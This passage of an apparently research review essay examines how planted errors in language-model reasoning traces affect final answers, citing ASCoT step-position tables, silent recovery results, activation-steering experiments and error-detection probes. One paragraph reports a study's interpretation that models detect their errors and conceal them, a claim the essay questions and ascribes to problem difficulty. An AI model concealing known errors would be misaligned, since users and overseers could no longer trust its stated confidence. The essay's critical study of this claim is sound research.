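|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 4 | 2 | 2 | 14.6 |
| Number | 4 | 3 | 1 | 29.6 |
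| Number | 4 | 4 | 0 | 51.7 |
| Operator | 3 | 2 | 1 | 17.9 |
| Operator | 3 | 3 | 0 | 56.8 |
| Operator | 2 | 2 | 0 | 44.0 |

The ASCoT paper reports that mistakes late in a trace are more likely to make the answer wrong than early ones, a pattern it calls late-stage fragility. It suggests that a model becomes committed to its line of reasoning as it goes on. The paper's method, also called ASCoT, therefore checks late steps more strictly than early ones.

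The number of steps left after an error explains the table more simply. An operator error in step 2 lowers the score by 44.0 points when step 2 is the last step, but by only 17.9 when another step follows. For number errors, each additional step roughly halves the drop, as if the model had about an even chance of recovering at every step. This pattern would appear even if the model's tendency to revise its work never changed.

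The paper's own figures also conflict. An appendix gives losses of 59.9, 60.5 and 61.7 points for number errors at steps 2, 3 and 4, which would mean position hardly matters. Unless these figures come from a different test, the evidence for late-stage fragility is weak.

If the table is right, part of the disagreement comes from the last step. ASCoT's largest losses come from errors in the step that produces the answer, while the other study made no changes after the three-quarter point. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the loss also doubled between steps 2 and 3 of a four-step solution.

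The tasks probably account for some of the rest. Only about a tenth of the altered solutions in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* came from GSM8K. The others came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Many of the errors planted in these other solutions were false claims, such as a confident statement that a wrong option was the answer. A model that has already given several good reasons for option A can weigh them against a late claim for option B. But in a calculation, a late number combines the results of all the earlier steps, so a wrong one replaces everything the model had got right.

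The effect of position in that study is also hard to separate from length. Errors led to a wrong answer 19.7% of the time when one or two steps were left and 41.0% of the time when nine or more were left, but harder tasks may also have longer solutions. When three or four steps were left, the rates were 29.4% for early errors, 23.1% for middle ones and 30.6% for late ones, with no steady trend from early to late.

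Task difficulty mattered much more than the position of the error. Planted errors led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. On one hard arithmetic task, changed numbers and operators led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases. Numbers off by one had about the same effect as numbers more than doubled. In a statistical model of task difficulty and kind of error, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation. That analysis did not include position, but the range of wrong-answer rates across tasks was over three times the range across positions.

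Even on GSM8K, the two studies found very different effects of errors on accuracy. The kind of error may explain some of the gap. About four fifths of Gemma's GSM8K errors were changed operators, which led to a wrong answer 2.6% of the time, compared with 8.6% for changed numbers. But Qwen2.5-7B lost far more accuracy from both kinds, so differences between the models or in how they resumed the solution must also have mattered.

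Neither study tested errors early in a long reasoning trace. The ASCoT solutions in the table had at most four steps. The other study included a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, and errors led that model to a wrong answer in 2.7% to 16.8% of cases, depending on the test. However, the researchers altered only the short solution the model writes after its reasoning trace, so the correct reasoning was still in the context.

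### Whether models detect their mistakes

A model has to detect a mistake in some way to correct it, but it can bypass one without detecting it. The text alone often doesn't show which happened. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, a language model sorted harmless mistakes into silent bypasses and corrections, and the share it labeled as bypasses ranged from 4% to 89% depending on how the researchers worded its instructions.

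Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, looked inside reasoning models for signs that they detect errors. They had GPT-5 write the opening of a reasoning trace, ending with a wrong sum, and let four reasoning models continue it. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, of which she eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The opening ended with 3 + 4 = 6. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 concluded in its trace that she makes $20. But in the solution it wrote after the trace, it added 3 and 4 correctly and gave the right answer, $18.

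The three models distilled from R1 recovered silently in 55 to 78% of GSM8K cases, reaching a wrong conclusion in the trace but giving the right final answer. They corrected the error openly in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B recovered silently in 20% of cases and openly in 43%.

Phan and colleagues conclude that the models have a hidden ability to detect errors. The researchers removed the question from the context to check that the models weren't simply solving the problem again. The 32-billion-parameter model still recovered in 67% of cases, compared with 74% when the question was included. But the flawed trace still contained the 3 and the 4, so the model could have redone the sum from those. The recovery rate was 80% when the trace ended immediately after the false sum. A simpler explanation for all these results is that the model redoes the arithmetic as it writes out the solution, usually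 gets it right because the sum is easy, and so bypasses the error without detecting it.

Their next experiment gives better support for some kind of internal check. They averaged the model's internal activity while it wrote final answers after silent recovery, then subtracted the same average taken over runs with no planted error. The words most closely associated with the difference included "Wait", "Nope" and "however". Adding this difference to Qwen3-4B's activity raised its accuracy on GSM8K problems with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, while subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. On ordinary AIME problems, adding it helped each model solve at most two more problems out of 30.

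The models rarely recovered silently from their own errors. When no error was planted, the 32-billion-parameter model reached a wrong conclusion in the trace on 5.5% of GSM8K problems. It still gave the right final answer in about 9% of those cases, compared with 74% of all cases with a planted error. The 8-billion-parameter model gave the right answer in about 11% of the cases where it made its own error.

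This comparison exaggerates the difference between planted errors and the model's own. If the model makes a mistake and corrects it within the trace, the trace reaches the right conclusion and doesn't appear in these figures. The figures include only mistakes the model had already failed to correct while reasoning, so we would expect a low recovery rate.

### A signal that does not repair the reasoning

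Yuan, Su and colleagues (*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2026) studied models' own errors using a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They trained it to predict from the end of a trace whether the answer was wrong. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that it gives a random trace with a wrong answer a higher probability of error than a random trace with a right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

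The probe scored 0.95 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.85 for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. When asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, however, the model averaged 4.55 for wrong traces and 4.87 for right ones. After only the first step of a Qwen2.5-3B trace, the probe scored 0.79, while a classifier based on the words of that step scored 0.59.

Yuan and colleagues interpret this as the model detecting its errors and concealing them. But they report that the signal appears before any error is visible in the text, so the early signal can't be a reaction to a written mistake and may reflect how hard the problem is for the model.

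They tested this by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, error scores were still 0.55 standard deviations higher for wrong attempts. If the scores follow a bell curve, this corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.65, so much of the 0.95 AUROC seems to come from distinguishing hard problems from easy ones. For the model distilled from R1, wrong attempts did not score reliably higher, though only 14 problems had both right and wrong attempts.

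The researchers then tried four ways of using the signal to improve Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B:

- Shifting the model's internal activity away from the direction associated with errors raised accuracy by at most 4 points, and the strongest shift lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6.
- Using the probe to choose among 12 attempts gave the smaller model 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for a majority vote. At least one attempt was right on 88% of problems.
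- Having the model revise every answer lowered accuracy by 3 points. Revising only the answers known to be wrong raised it by 1 point.
- Copying internal activity from a right attempt into a new one lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and an equal blend of the two lowered it to zero.

They compare the signal to a thermometer, which measures a fever but can't cure it. The poor result with 12 attempts also fits the difficulty explanation. All attempts at a problem share its difficulty, so a probe that mainly measures difficulty can't choose well among them. The collapse after copying activity is weaker evidence, because inserting activity from one text into another could disrupt the model whether or not the signal affects its reasoning.

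None of the four repairs involved a reasoning model, so the study doesn't show whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to act on such a signal. Reasoning models do express some of their doubts in the text. In the *ReasoningFlow* traces for AIME and GPQA, 78% of the steps that the model later approved were right, compared with 46% of those it later criticised.

### What planted errors can show

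Researchers can show that an error caused a wrong answer by planting the error in a trace. In an unedited trace, a hard problem may have caused both.

But planted errors don't show how often or where a model makes mistakes. They can also be easier to correct than a model's own errors, as Wu, Kapur and colleagues found in multiplication and Sudoku. In both position studies, researchers planted errors in correct solutions, so the model had usually shown that it could solve the problem. A planted error is also isolated, whereas a model that misreads the cafeteria problem and takes the 20 apples for a delivery may write "23 + 20 = 43" and get the same result each time it checks the sum.

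Correcting a model's own first mistake would combine the advantages of both approaches. Researchers could sample many continuations from the original trace and from a copy with that one line corrected, then compare how often each reaches the right answer. The difference would measure the damage the mistake did. If the model still failed after the correction, the mistake was probably a sign that the model could not solve the problem. Sadi and colleagues made this kind of correction in factual answers, but they counted later errors in the text rather than comparing final accuracy.
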